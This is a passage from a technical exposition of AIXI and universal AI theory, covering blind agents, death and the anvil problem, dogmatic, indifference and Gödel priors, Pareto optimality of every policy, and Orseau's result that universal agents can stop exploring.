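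The newly arrived robot in the example would make the same choice if switching off its sensors were permanent. Its beliefs don't change while the sensors are off, so if it prefers to switch them off today, it would also prefer to keep them off tomorrow. The option of switching them back on is worth nothing to the robot because it expects never to use it. The option would be worth something if the robot expected to receive news while its sensors were off, such as a message from an engineer that arrived by some other route.

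### Blank observations with the reward left on

If a switch blanks only the robot's observations, the robot can still learn from its rewards. Suppose it has to put a parcel into one of two chutes each day. Exactly one chute is open, and a lamp shows which. The right choice earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Without the lamp, the robot must guess, but it can infer from the reward afterwards which chute was open.

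Suppose the left chute is open on 70% of days, but the robot starts out believing, at odds of nine to one, that the right chute is. Each day's reward shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by about 0.34 on average, so the odds become even after about six and a half days. From then on the robot tends to choose the left chute and earns 0.7 a day, whereas with the lamp it would earn 1 a day. The robot can correct any belief that affects the rewards it receives.

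AIXI can't gain by blanking its observations if doing so changes nothing else. An agent with working sensors can follow any policy open to a blind agent by ignoring what it observes, so the best value it can achieve is at least as high. Extra observations can't overload AIXI, because it has unlimited computing power. It has a reason to go blind only if keeping its sensors on would reduce its reward or expose it to danger.

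Even a small reduction in reward for observing can be enough to keep an agent blind. Suppose that reading the lamp uses power, so that a correct delivery earns 0.9 with observations on and 1 with them off. The robot gives probability $q$ to the lamp working and $1-q$ to its being dead, and one look would tell it which is true. With $\gamma=0.9$, looking has value $0.9q+0.693(1-q)$, which exceeds the 0.7 from staying blind when $q$ is above about 0.034. A robot with $q=0.02$ therefore doesn't look. Its rewards while blind are the same whether or not the lamp works, so they never change $q$. If the lamp does work, the robot continues to fall short by 0.2, and it is trapped if it can't turn its observations back on.

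### AIXI and death

A permanent blackout with a reward of 0 is equivalent to death for an agent like AIXI. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that some environments in AIXI's class give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability,

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

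as the chance that the agent dies at step $t$. If no percept arrives, the history doesn't grow, and the agent can't act again because a policy only gives actions for complete histories. They then compare this with a world in which the agent instead enters a state that gives the same percept and a reward of 0 forever. Every policy has the same value in both worlds, because the rewards after death add nothing to the sum.

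The value of death is thus fixed at 0 even if the designers shift all the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which would normally change no decision, can therefore change whether the agent seeks death. The effect of the robot's default reward likewise depends on how it compares with the other rewards.

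An agent that doesn't know its environment can become more confident that it is safe just by surviving. Suppose that every step carries a 10% risk of death whatever the agent does, and that the agent is weighing this world against a safe one that gives the same percepts in the same proportions. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. If the odds were even at the start, the agent gives the dangerous world a probability of less than 1% after 44 steps, although the next step is as risky as the first. Only its own death could count as evidence for the dangerous world, and it can't learn from that, so it never receives the disappointing percept that would normally correct an overestimate.

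Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never rise along any history, provided the safe counterpart is among the environments the agent considers. They also prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows goes to zero. In a world with a constant risk of death, almost every agent eventually dies, so this limit describes only the increasingly rare runs in which the agent is still alive. The odds, however, fall as soon as the agent survives its first dangerous step.

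An agent's beliefs about paths it doesn't take can stay unchanged. In another example, one action is always safe and the other means jumping off a cliff to certain death. AIXI keeps taking the safe action. On that path, the hypothesis that jumping is deadly and the hypothesis that it is safe predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but not that it is immortal. Its untested fear is correct, while the blind robot's fear of the surge is false, but neither agent can tell from its percepts whether its fear is correct.

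### Missing percepts as ignorance

The missing probability need not represent death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that no algorithm can identify which programs will keep making predictions forever, so a universal mixture has to include some that stop. When one stops, the agent may simply have no prediction from it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

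On their alternative reading, the agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures and values a policy by the worst case. They illustrate the problem with an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time. The reward of 2 exceeds the usual limit of 1. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 has value 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how one treats the missing probability.

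| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible future | 4/3 | 2 |
| Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 | 2 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the 2/3 and note that the worst-case value is higher. It is 4/3 because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst future after a missing percept gives a reward of 1 per step. Rescaling removes the risk, leaving a reward of 2 at every step.

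The missing probability in AIXI's predictions can be read as the chance of death or as ignorance about a future that the agent assumes will be the worst possible. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. AIXI therefore makes the same choices on either reading when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter add that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. A less pessimistic agent would place a higher value on a future it can't predict and would take more risks to reach it.

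### The anvil problem

In the blind robot examples, the robot always considered the true world possible. The anvil problem is a different failure, in which an agent destroys its own hardware because it can't represent itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist. AIXI assumes that it acts on the environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, much as a person playing a video game doesn't expect the game to alter their mind. No computable world can contain AIXI, because AIXI's choices are not computable. Critics concluded that an AIXI running on a real machine might drop an anvil on that machine to see what happens.

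AIXI does consider worlds in which its percepts end, as the work on death shows, so critics can't object that it has no concept of an ending. In the discussion of his essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that a program that stops predicts the end of everything, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. AIXI's experience also gives it little reason to favour such a program. Stopping after an anvil falls takes extra instructions, which make the program longer, and no earlier percept supports them.

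*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay in dialogue form, also includes a defender of AIXI, who replies that AIXI's hypotheses can include parts of its own hardware if that gives the simplest explanation of its percepts, and that engineers could add a sense of its own computer memory. In the discussion, a commenter imagines AIXI spread over several machines that share their data. When one machine is destroyed, its sensors send blanks and AIXI can no longer act there. AIXI could learn from this that losing a machine means losing reward, and apply the lesson to all of them, just as the robot with two cameras could learn from restarting one. Another commenter objects that AIXI would learn nothing about its own death from watching a twin's destruction, since its own percepts continue.

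Another commenter says such mistakes would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched over them. Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one. So the dispute is partly about what AIXI could learn from harmless experience before it gets near an anvil.

Cole Wyeth has proposed a repair that relies on experience of this kind. Suppose AIXI chooses to turn left, but an electrode in its hardware makes the wheels turn right. On the natural way of extending AIXI to such cases, the history records "right" as the action, as if a clumsy friend had briefly taken over the controls. AIXI sees a right turn after the action "right" and finds nothing to explain. In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step:

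$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

AIXI then treats these recalculated choices as its real history. The recorded action is "left" but the camera shows a right turn, so AIXI needs a hypothesis about what happens between its choices and the movement of its wheels.

Wyeth proves that when something interferes with the actions of an agent of this kind, it receives the same percepts with the same probabilities as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that contains the interference. If the interference is computable, that environment is one that AIXI considers. Engineers could therefore tamper harmlessly with the machine to let AIXI learn how physical damage alters its actions. AIXI could then infer that a falling anvil might permanently alter its actions and leave it with a reward of 0.

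The theorem covers the interference, but the step from harmless tampering to the anvil is an informal argument. That argument also depends on someone having built a very good approximation of AIXI, and on the tampering coming first. Without evidence from earlier tampering, an agent could have the right hypothesis in its class and still give it too little weight, like the robot that wrongly fears the surge. Wyeth doesn't claim to solve every problem of an agent that is part of its world. Any real machine would only approximate the optimal choices, and it isn't clear how it would interpret its own past errors.

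A more direct idea is to let the agent predict both its actions and its percepts from a single universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that its predictions can fail even in an environment that just returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability can't fall below the prior weight of this environment, which assigns probability 1 to every percept.

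The harmful sequence of actions can't be computable, and the theorem treats the actions as if an opponent had picked them. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment in their class, as long as percepts keep coming. It is not known whether this extends to environments that involve chance. They regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to the problem. Its class of environments includes worlds that can consult a special oracle, which makes it possible to include worlds that contain the agent itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat upgrades to its own hardware.

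## How can a universal prior keep AIXI on any policy?

The robots in the earlier examples got stuck because each started with one unlucky belief, about a corridor or a power grid. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can get stuck in a similar way, even though it gives weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy, they constructed a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects slightly more than zero reward from doing so. The policy may be to stand still, walk in circles or give wrong answers on purpose. They call this the dogmatic prior because AIXI conforms to an arbitrary policy to avoid "hell", a state in which every later reward is 0.

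### The theorem and its proof

Let $\pi$ be a computable policy that picks a single action after each history, let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and let $\varepsilon$ be any number above 0. According to the theorem, there is a second universal mixture $\xi'$ with the following property. If the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout the history $h$, and

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon,$$

then $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$. The condition concerns the value that the original mixture $\xi$ expects from $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes.

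The proof starts with an environment $\rho$ that punishes disobedience. While every action agrees with $\pi$, $\rho$ gives each percept the same probability as $\xi$ does. From the first action that differs, it returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever:

$$\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\begin{cases}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)&\text{if } a_1,\dots,a_t\text{ all agree with }\pi,\\[2pt] 1&\text{if some action differed and } e_t=(\text{blank},0),\\[2pt] 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

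This environment must belong to the class that AIXI considers. It does, because a program can approximate $\xi$ ever more closely from below, which is all that membership requires, and can check each action against $\pi$. The policy $\pi$ has to be computable so that the program can make this check.

The next step mixes $\rho$ with the original mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\rho+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

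The original prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class, and multiplying those weights by $\varepsilon/2$ leaves them positive. The weights of a universal prior only have to be positive and add up to at most 1, so $\xi'$ also comes from a universal prior. This new prior rules out no environment that the original allowed.

Suppose that the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and write $\xi(h)$ for the probability that $\xi$ gives to the percepts in $h$. Since $\rho(h)=\xi(h)$, the posterior weight of $\rho$ is

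$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels, so this weight never changes while the agent obeys. The original mixture keeps the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

It remains to compare the two choices. If the agent continues with $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, which is above $\varepsilon$. If the agent departs, $\rho$ gives it 0 and $\xi$ can promise it at most 1. Departing is therefore worth at most

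$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

Obeying is better than any departure, which completes the proof.

Take $\varepsilon=0.01$. The prior weights are 0.5 for $\rho$ and 0.005 for the original mixture. They don't need to add up to 1, because the posterior weights depend only on their ratio. The posterior weight of $\rho$ is 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, and that of the original mixture is about 1%. Suppose that after a thousand steps, following $\pi$ has value 0.3 under the original mixture and departing from it has value 0.9. Ordinary AIXI would depart. Under the dogmatic prior, departing is worth only about 0.0099 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the agent keeps following $\pi$.

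The agent still learns. As long as it follows $\pi$, it makes the same predictions as ordinary AIXI would on that policy, because the two parts of the mixture agree there. Leike later reworked the proof in a way that shows what the agent cannot learn. He pairs every environment $\nu$ with a twin that behaves like $\nu$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever after a departure. The new prior moves the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. Evidence can shift belief from one pair to another, but within a pair the odds stay at least 99 to 1 in favour of the punishing twin when $\varepsilon=0.01$. This version also covers classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

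### When the agent breaks out

The theorem guarantees that the agent follows the policy while the policy's value stays above $\varepsilon$, but the agent may still follow it below $\varepsilon$. After a departure, $\rho$ gives 0 reward whatever the agent does, so the best departure is worth $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ times what ordinary AIXI would expect from it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is 1/101, so if ordinary AIXI would expect 0.6 from departing, the dogmatic agent expects about 0.006. It stays with a policy worth 0.008, although that is below $\varepsilon$, and it leaves one that will keep yielding 0.004. Leike and Hutter explain that the agent departs only when it expects little further reward from the policy.

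Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the punishing environment permanently stops affecting its decisions. If the first percept afterwards brings any reward above 0, the punishing environment drops out of the mixture, because it gave that percept a probability of 0. If the reward is 0, the punishing environment survives and even gains weight, but it no longer affects any decision because it now predicts a reward of 0 for every action. In both cases the agent goes on to act as ordinary AIXI would after the same history. The same would happen if an engineer pushed the robot off its policy once. While the agent stays on $\pi$, however, its belief in the punishment can survive any amount of experience.

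The original mixture may undervalue $\pi$ before the agent has learned what $\pi$ is worth, but a small enough $\varepsilon$ can still keep the agent from leaving. The mixture's estimate of $\pi$'s value is never 0, because the mixture always gives some weight to a world in which $\pi$ earns rewards from now on, and in the long run the estimate approaches the true value. In a deterministic environment where the true value stays above some positive level, the estimates therefore have a positive lower bound, and the agent never leaves $\pi$ if $\varepsilon$ is below that bound. If the environment is stochastic, a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent on $\pi$ forever with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

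### Bandits, loops and wrong predictions

In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. Suppose that one arm always gives a reward of 0.05 and the other always gives 0.9, and let $\pi$ always play the first. The dogmatic agent never tries the second arm, whereas Rothschild's firm could end up at the wrong price only after bad luck with the right one. Whoever designs the prior decides which arm the agent plays. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because it believes that it could not come back from trying the second arm.

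The same holds for a loop in a Markov decision process. Suppose a robot walks around four rooms and receives a reward of 0.2 in one of them and nothing in the others, while a door in each room leads to a hall where the reward is 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loop is worth between 0.042 and 0.058, depending on where the robot is. This is always more than $\varepsilon=0.01$, so a dogmatic prior with that $\varepsilon$ can keep the robot walking the loop once it has learned the loop's rewards.

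Even if the robot can always return from the hall to the rooms, Hutter's self-optimising theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. The theorem covers such recoverable processes when the horizon grows without limit, but it requires the agent's mixture to contain only recoverable processes, and AIXI's mixture always contains worlds with no way back. Leike and Hutter name mixtures restricted to recoverable processes as a notable exception to their result. A dogmatic prior can't be built from recoverable processes alone, because it needs a permanent hell, which is not recoverable.

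Prediction is the most surprising case, because AIXI's mixture is so good at it. Suppose the agent must guess the next bit of a computable sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Let $\pi$ guess every third bit correctly and the others incorrectly. It earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value never falls below about 0.30, because a correct guess is never more than two steps away. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, AIXI follows $\pi$ forever, even though it comes to expect a reward of 0 for two of every three guesses.

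### Why a one-step horizon escapes

This failure disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward. When $\pi$ is about to guess wrongly, a far-sighted agent still obeys so that it can be rewarded for a later correct guess. An agent with a one-step horizon ignores later rewards, so the threat of hell has no effect on it. Once the original mixture assigns probability close to 1 to $\pi$'s next guess earning 0, obeying is worth almost nothing, while departing is worth at least $0.0099$ times the weight that the original mixture gives to the true environment. This weight doesn't shrink, so the agent eventually guesses differently, and the first reward it receives for doing so refutes $\rho$.

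*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, gives a general bound for this case. If the shortest program for the sequence has $K$ bits, an agent with a one-step horizon makes at most $2^K$ errors, up to a constant factor. The agent picks the guess that has the most weight of surviving programs predicting a reward of 1. The correct program gives the right guess a weight of $2^{-K}$, so whenever the agent guesses wrongly, the programs that predicted a reward for the wrong guess have a total weight of at least $2^{-K}$. The error rules out those programs, and since the total weight was at most 1 at the start, this can happen at most $2^K$ times.

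For $K=10$ this bound allows 1,024 errors, whereas a pure predictor makes at most 10. An error by AIXI may remove only a small fixed amount of weight instead of half of what remains. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to $K$ also holds for AIXI, and could not construct a sequence on which it made many more errors than that.

The same reasoning applies to the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the true environment's weight is 200 times smaller than before and the total weight is 0.505, so the limit on the agent's total errors rises by a factor of 101, to about 103,000 for $K=10$. But Hutter warns that a one-step horizon is not enough for harder problems. An agent with that horizon would never give up a reward now to gain several later.

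A prior can also have a large effect on exploration without being designed to do harm. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2016) tested an approximation of AIXI in a small maze with one dispenser, which gave reward with probability 0.75 when the agent stood on it. An agent whose beliefs allowed for only one dispenser stopped exploring once it had found it. Another agent modelled each tile separately and gave each a high probability of being a dispenser, so finding one did not change its beliefs about the rest. It kept exploring although there was nothing more to find, and received less reward on average.

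### Copying a policy in every environment

The dogmatic prior also lets one AIXI imitate any computable policy in all environments at once. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy $\pi$ and every tolerance $\delta>0$ there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that AIXI with this mixture satisfies

$$\big|V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\nu}-V^{\pi}_{\nu}\big|<\delta$$

in every environment $\nu$, measured from the first step. This includes environments that no computer could simulate, although AIXI gives them no weight.

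The proof relies on distant rewards counting for little. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the effective horizon is 44 steps. The agent has finitely many actions and percepts, so it can meet only finitely many histories in that time. After each of these histories, $\pi$ has positive value under the original mixture. One can therefore choose a dogmatic threshold below the smallest of these values. AIXI then takes $\pi$'s actions for all 44 steps, whatever percepts it receives, and its later behaviour changes the value by less than 0.01.

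If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, rewards after step $m$ don't count. For every policy that picks a single action after each history, there is then a universal mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal until the lifetime ends. The policy need not be computable, because a finite table can list its action after every history of up to $m$ steps.

### The indifference prior

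A finite lifetime also allows another kind of bad prior, which makes AIXI indifferent to its actions. Leike and Hutter construct this indifference prior by changing the universal machine. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine $U'$, every program begins with $m$ extra bits. On each of the first $m$ steps, $U'$ flips the agent's action only if the corresponding extra bit is 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the old machine $U$ with the resulting actions.

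The prior treats the bits of a program as fair coin flips. In AIXI's beliefs, each action therefore has a probability of 1/2 of turning into the other one, independently of what happens on other steps. The mixture for the new machine is

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,s),$$

where $s$ runs through all $2^m$ sequences of $m$ actions. The agent's own actions do not appear on the right-hand side. Its rewards have the same distribution whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. What AIXI actually does depends entirely on how its designers break ties. With more than two actions, the machine can shift each action by a random number of places around a circle instead of flipping it.

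Suppose a robot goes right for ten days and gets a reward of 1 each time. One explanation is that the world rewards going right and the first ten extra bits were all 0. Another is that the world rewards going left and the bits were all 1, so each step to the right became a step to the left. Both predict the same ten rewards, so the rewards don't change the odds between them, and neither explanation helps predict the eleventh bit. On day 11, either action is as likely to be reversed as not, so the robot values both equally.

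The dogmatic prior makes AIXI expect disaster from every policy except one. Under the indifference prior, AIXI expects nothing bad from any action, and a single mixture makes all policies equally good. Low rewards can make a dogmatic agent leave its policy, but no percept in the first $m$ steps can give the indifferent agent a preference. Unlike the dogmatic prior, the indifference prior requires a limit on the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps on the same machine, its later actions are no longer flipped at random, and the theorem no longer applies.

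### The Gödel prior

Leike describes a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, which affects AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps in each round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value its policy will achieve. A program could be selected because it overstates this value, so AIXItl accepts only programs that it can prove never do so.

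AIXItl checks all proofs up to a fixed length $n$ in a formal system and keeps every program that a proof certifies. In each round it runs these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest claimed value. The aim is to do at least as well as the best agent within these limits whose claimed values have a short enough proof. In Leike's example the formal system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers.

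The Gödel prior uses a universal machine $U'$ with an additional instruction. After $k$ actions, $U'$ first spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a promised value of 2, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the old machine $U$.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always behave identically, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. If it could certify even one program on $U'$, it could also prove its own consistency, because it can prove that a contradiction would lead every program to promise 2 and so make every certificate false. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. AIXItl therefore certifies no programs, however large $t$, $l$ and $n$ are, and never acts.

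Unlike the other two priors, the Gödel prior doesn't distort what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, since $U$ and $U'$ produce the same outputs. AIXI doesn't rely on proofs, so it would choose the same actions on either machine. AIXItl fails because it requires a proof that doesn't exist in its formal system. More computing time doesn't help, and a stronger formal system is open to the same problem, because one can build the same search for that system. Leike adds that AIXItl is also vulnerable to the dogmatic and indifference priors.

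### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims to give strong arguments that AIXI is universally optimal. One of them is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. This is true because every environment has positive weight in AIXI's mixture, so a policy that beat AIXI in this sense would also have a higher average value, and no policy has a higher average than AIXI.

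Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must take different actions after some history $h'$ that both can produce, at a step $k$ when future rewards still count. Let $\alpha$ be the action that $\pi$ takes after $h'$.

Now construct an environment that repeats the percepts in $h'$ up to step $k$. If the agent then takes action $\alpha$, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it takes any other action, it receives 0 forever. Both policies earn the same rewards before step $k$, and from then on $\pi$ gets everything and $\tilde\pi$ gets nothing. At the start, the difference in value is

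$$V^{\pi}-V^{\tilde\pi}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0.$$

So $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment belongs to the class because it is computable, even if $\pi$ is not. A program for it needs to store only a finite history and one action.

For example, let $\pi$ always go left and let $\tilde\pi$ go left for two days and right from the third day on. The new environment gives the same rewards on the first two days and then 1 forever for going left or 0 forever for going right. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of $\pi$ is higher by 0.81. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it rewards $\pi$ and punishes its rival. Every policy has such environments, so every policy passes the test. Leike extended the proof to policies that choose their actions at random. The environments in the proof need only finitely many states,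 so every policy also passes in much smaller classes than AIXI's.

Hutter had described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. But every policy meets this condition, so it can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the first action on its list.

### Intelligence depends on the machine

Hutter also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which compares the policies' values averaged over all environments with the weights of the prior. No policy beats AIXI on this average. Leike shows that this amounts to having the highest score on an intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They wanted to measure how well an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments, and the score of a policy $\pi$ is

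$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

with all values taken at the start. AIXI has the highest score almost by definition, since it maximises the value under $\xi$. But this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same mixture.

In the first case, the measure stays fixed and AIXI's prior changes. The policy with the lowest possible score minimises expected reward under $\xi$. That policy is not computable, but a program can store its actions for the first few hundred steps and score almost as low, because later rewards count for little. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI copy this program. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI with the wrong universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

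One can instead keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Let $a_1$ be AIXI's first action. The new measure puts weight 0.99 on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is $a_1$ and reward 1 forever otherwise, and puts the remaining 0.01 on the original mixture. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new weights still form a universal prior, so this is a legitimate version of the measure, although the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

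Conversely, any computable policy $\pi$, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under some prior. If the prior is dogmatic about $\pi$, AIXI has the highest score and earns almost the same as $\pi$ in every environment, so $\pi$ scores almost as much. When $\pi$ does nothing, the highest score may be low, because the dogmatic prior lowers the value of every alternative without raising the value of $\pi$.

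Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike thinks these results seriously challenge that view, and until someone offers new arguments, he treats AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its class of environments is so general. But it warns that AIXI's optimality depends on the prior, and gives the dogmatic prior as its main example.

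## Would a better choice of prior solve the problem?

A better prior would only partly solve the problem. A designer can avoid the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter used to show that some universal priors are very bad. But Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that for every fixed universal prior, there is a computable environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent falls short of optimal behavior forever. He extended this result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The theorem applies to any universal prior, however reasonable, because the environment is constructed after the prior is chosen.

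### An agent that stops looking

The steps below follow the proof in Leike's thesis, with the robot as the agent. In the environment $\mu$, the left corridor always yields a reward of 0.5. The right corridor leads into a tunnel that yields 0 at every step and eventually returns the robot to the start. The tunnel gets longer over time. A robot that enters at step $t$ needs $H_t(1/t)$ steps to get through. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is 44 steps at step 100 and 88 at step 10,000. The best policy in $\mu$ is always to go left, which has value 1/2.

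The rewards that come after the tunnel carry at most $1/t$ of the remaining weight, by the definition of the effective horizon. So when the robot enters the tunnel, its policy is worth at most $1/t$, whatever it does afterwards.

Suppose the Bayes-optimal robot entered the tunnel infinitely often. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value, so at later and later entries the robot would expect a value close to 0. But its expected value can't fall that far. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The robot could also stay left, which would earn 0.5 a step if $\mu$ is true. Hence, whenever it is at the start,

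$$V^*_\xi(h)\;\ge\;w(\mu\mid h)\,V^*_\mu(h)\;\ge\;\frac{w(\mu)}{2}.$$

The two conclusions contradict each other, so the robot enters the tunnel only finitely often. After some step $t_0$ it never goes right again.

For example, if $w(\mu)=0.01$, the robot's expected value at the start is always at least 0.005. Entering at step 1,000 is worth at most 0.001, so the robot would do it only if it overestimated its policy's value by a factor of five or more. It can make errors this large only finitely often, because its estimate converges. The proof doesn't show when the last visit happens.

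Let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$. From then on, going right brings a reward of 1 at every step. The robot no longer goes right, and the left corridor still yields 0.5, so it receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. It therefore takes the same actions and stays left. It earns 0.5 a step when it could earn 1, so its shortfall is 1/2 at every later step. Its average shortfall also approaches 1/2, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

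Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent eventually judges its present strategy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it misses any later improvement.

A different prior would change $t_0$, and the robot might then do well in this $\nu$. But the same argument gives another environment in which a robot with the new prior fails. These environments are computable even though AIXI is not, because a program for $\nu$ only has to contain the number $t_0$. Every universal prior therefore gives $\nu$ some weight, so the robot never rules out the improvement.

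That weight may be very small. If $t_0$ is about a million, writing it down can take 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends, so $\nu$ may have less than a millionth of the weight of $\mu$. The theorem is therefore compatible with Genewein and colleagues' claim that AIXI is optimal on average, because a loss in $\nu$ hardly affects that average.

### What the proof assumes

The discount function must be computable so that a program can calculate the tunnel's length. The weights must have a finite sum, and infinitely many of them must be positive. The horizon can stay constant or grow. With Lattimore and Hutter's weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the tunnel at step 100 is 9,900 steps long instead of 44, and the rest of the proof is the same.

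The class of environments has to contain $\mu$ and every possible $\nu$, as any class that includes all computable environments does. Both $\mu$ and $\nu$ are deterministic, so bad luck plays no part. Neither contains a permanent hell, so the robot can stop exploring without fearing one.

The proof requires an environment that can change at an arbitrary time and a tunnel whose length has no limit. Multi-armed bandits and Markov decision processes with finitely many states allow neither, so the theorem doesn't apply to classes that contain only these environments.

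### The search for a natural machine

A designer might accept failure in a few improbable environments but still want to rule out dogmatic priors. Since the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the designer could look for a machine that is natural in some mathematical sense. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to find a probability distribution over all universal computers that would favour the natural ones.

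He starts with a computer $U_{\text{nice}}$ that most people would judge simple, and a string $s$ of a million coin flips. On random input, $U_{\text{nice}}$ prints $s$ with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a computer $U_{\text{bad}}$ that prints $s$ if its input is a single 0. If its input begins with a 1, it ignores that bit and behaves like $U_{\text{nice}}$. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is also universal, but it prints $s$ with probability above 1/2.

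$U_{\text{bad}}$ needs only one bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because it has to be given the whole of $s$. Müller proposed that unnatural computers are hard to imitate in general.

To apply this to all computers at once, he considers a random walk. After reading a 0, a computer $C$ processes the rest of its input as another computer $C_0$ would, so $C_0(y)=C(0y)$. After reading a 1, it acts like a computer $C_1$. If $C$ is universal, at least one of these two is also universal. The walk moves from $C$ to whichever is universal, and if both are, a coin toss decides. It always moves from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U_{\text{nice}}$, but returning requires a very long run of particular coin tosses.

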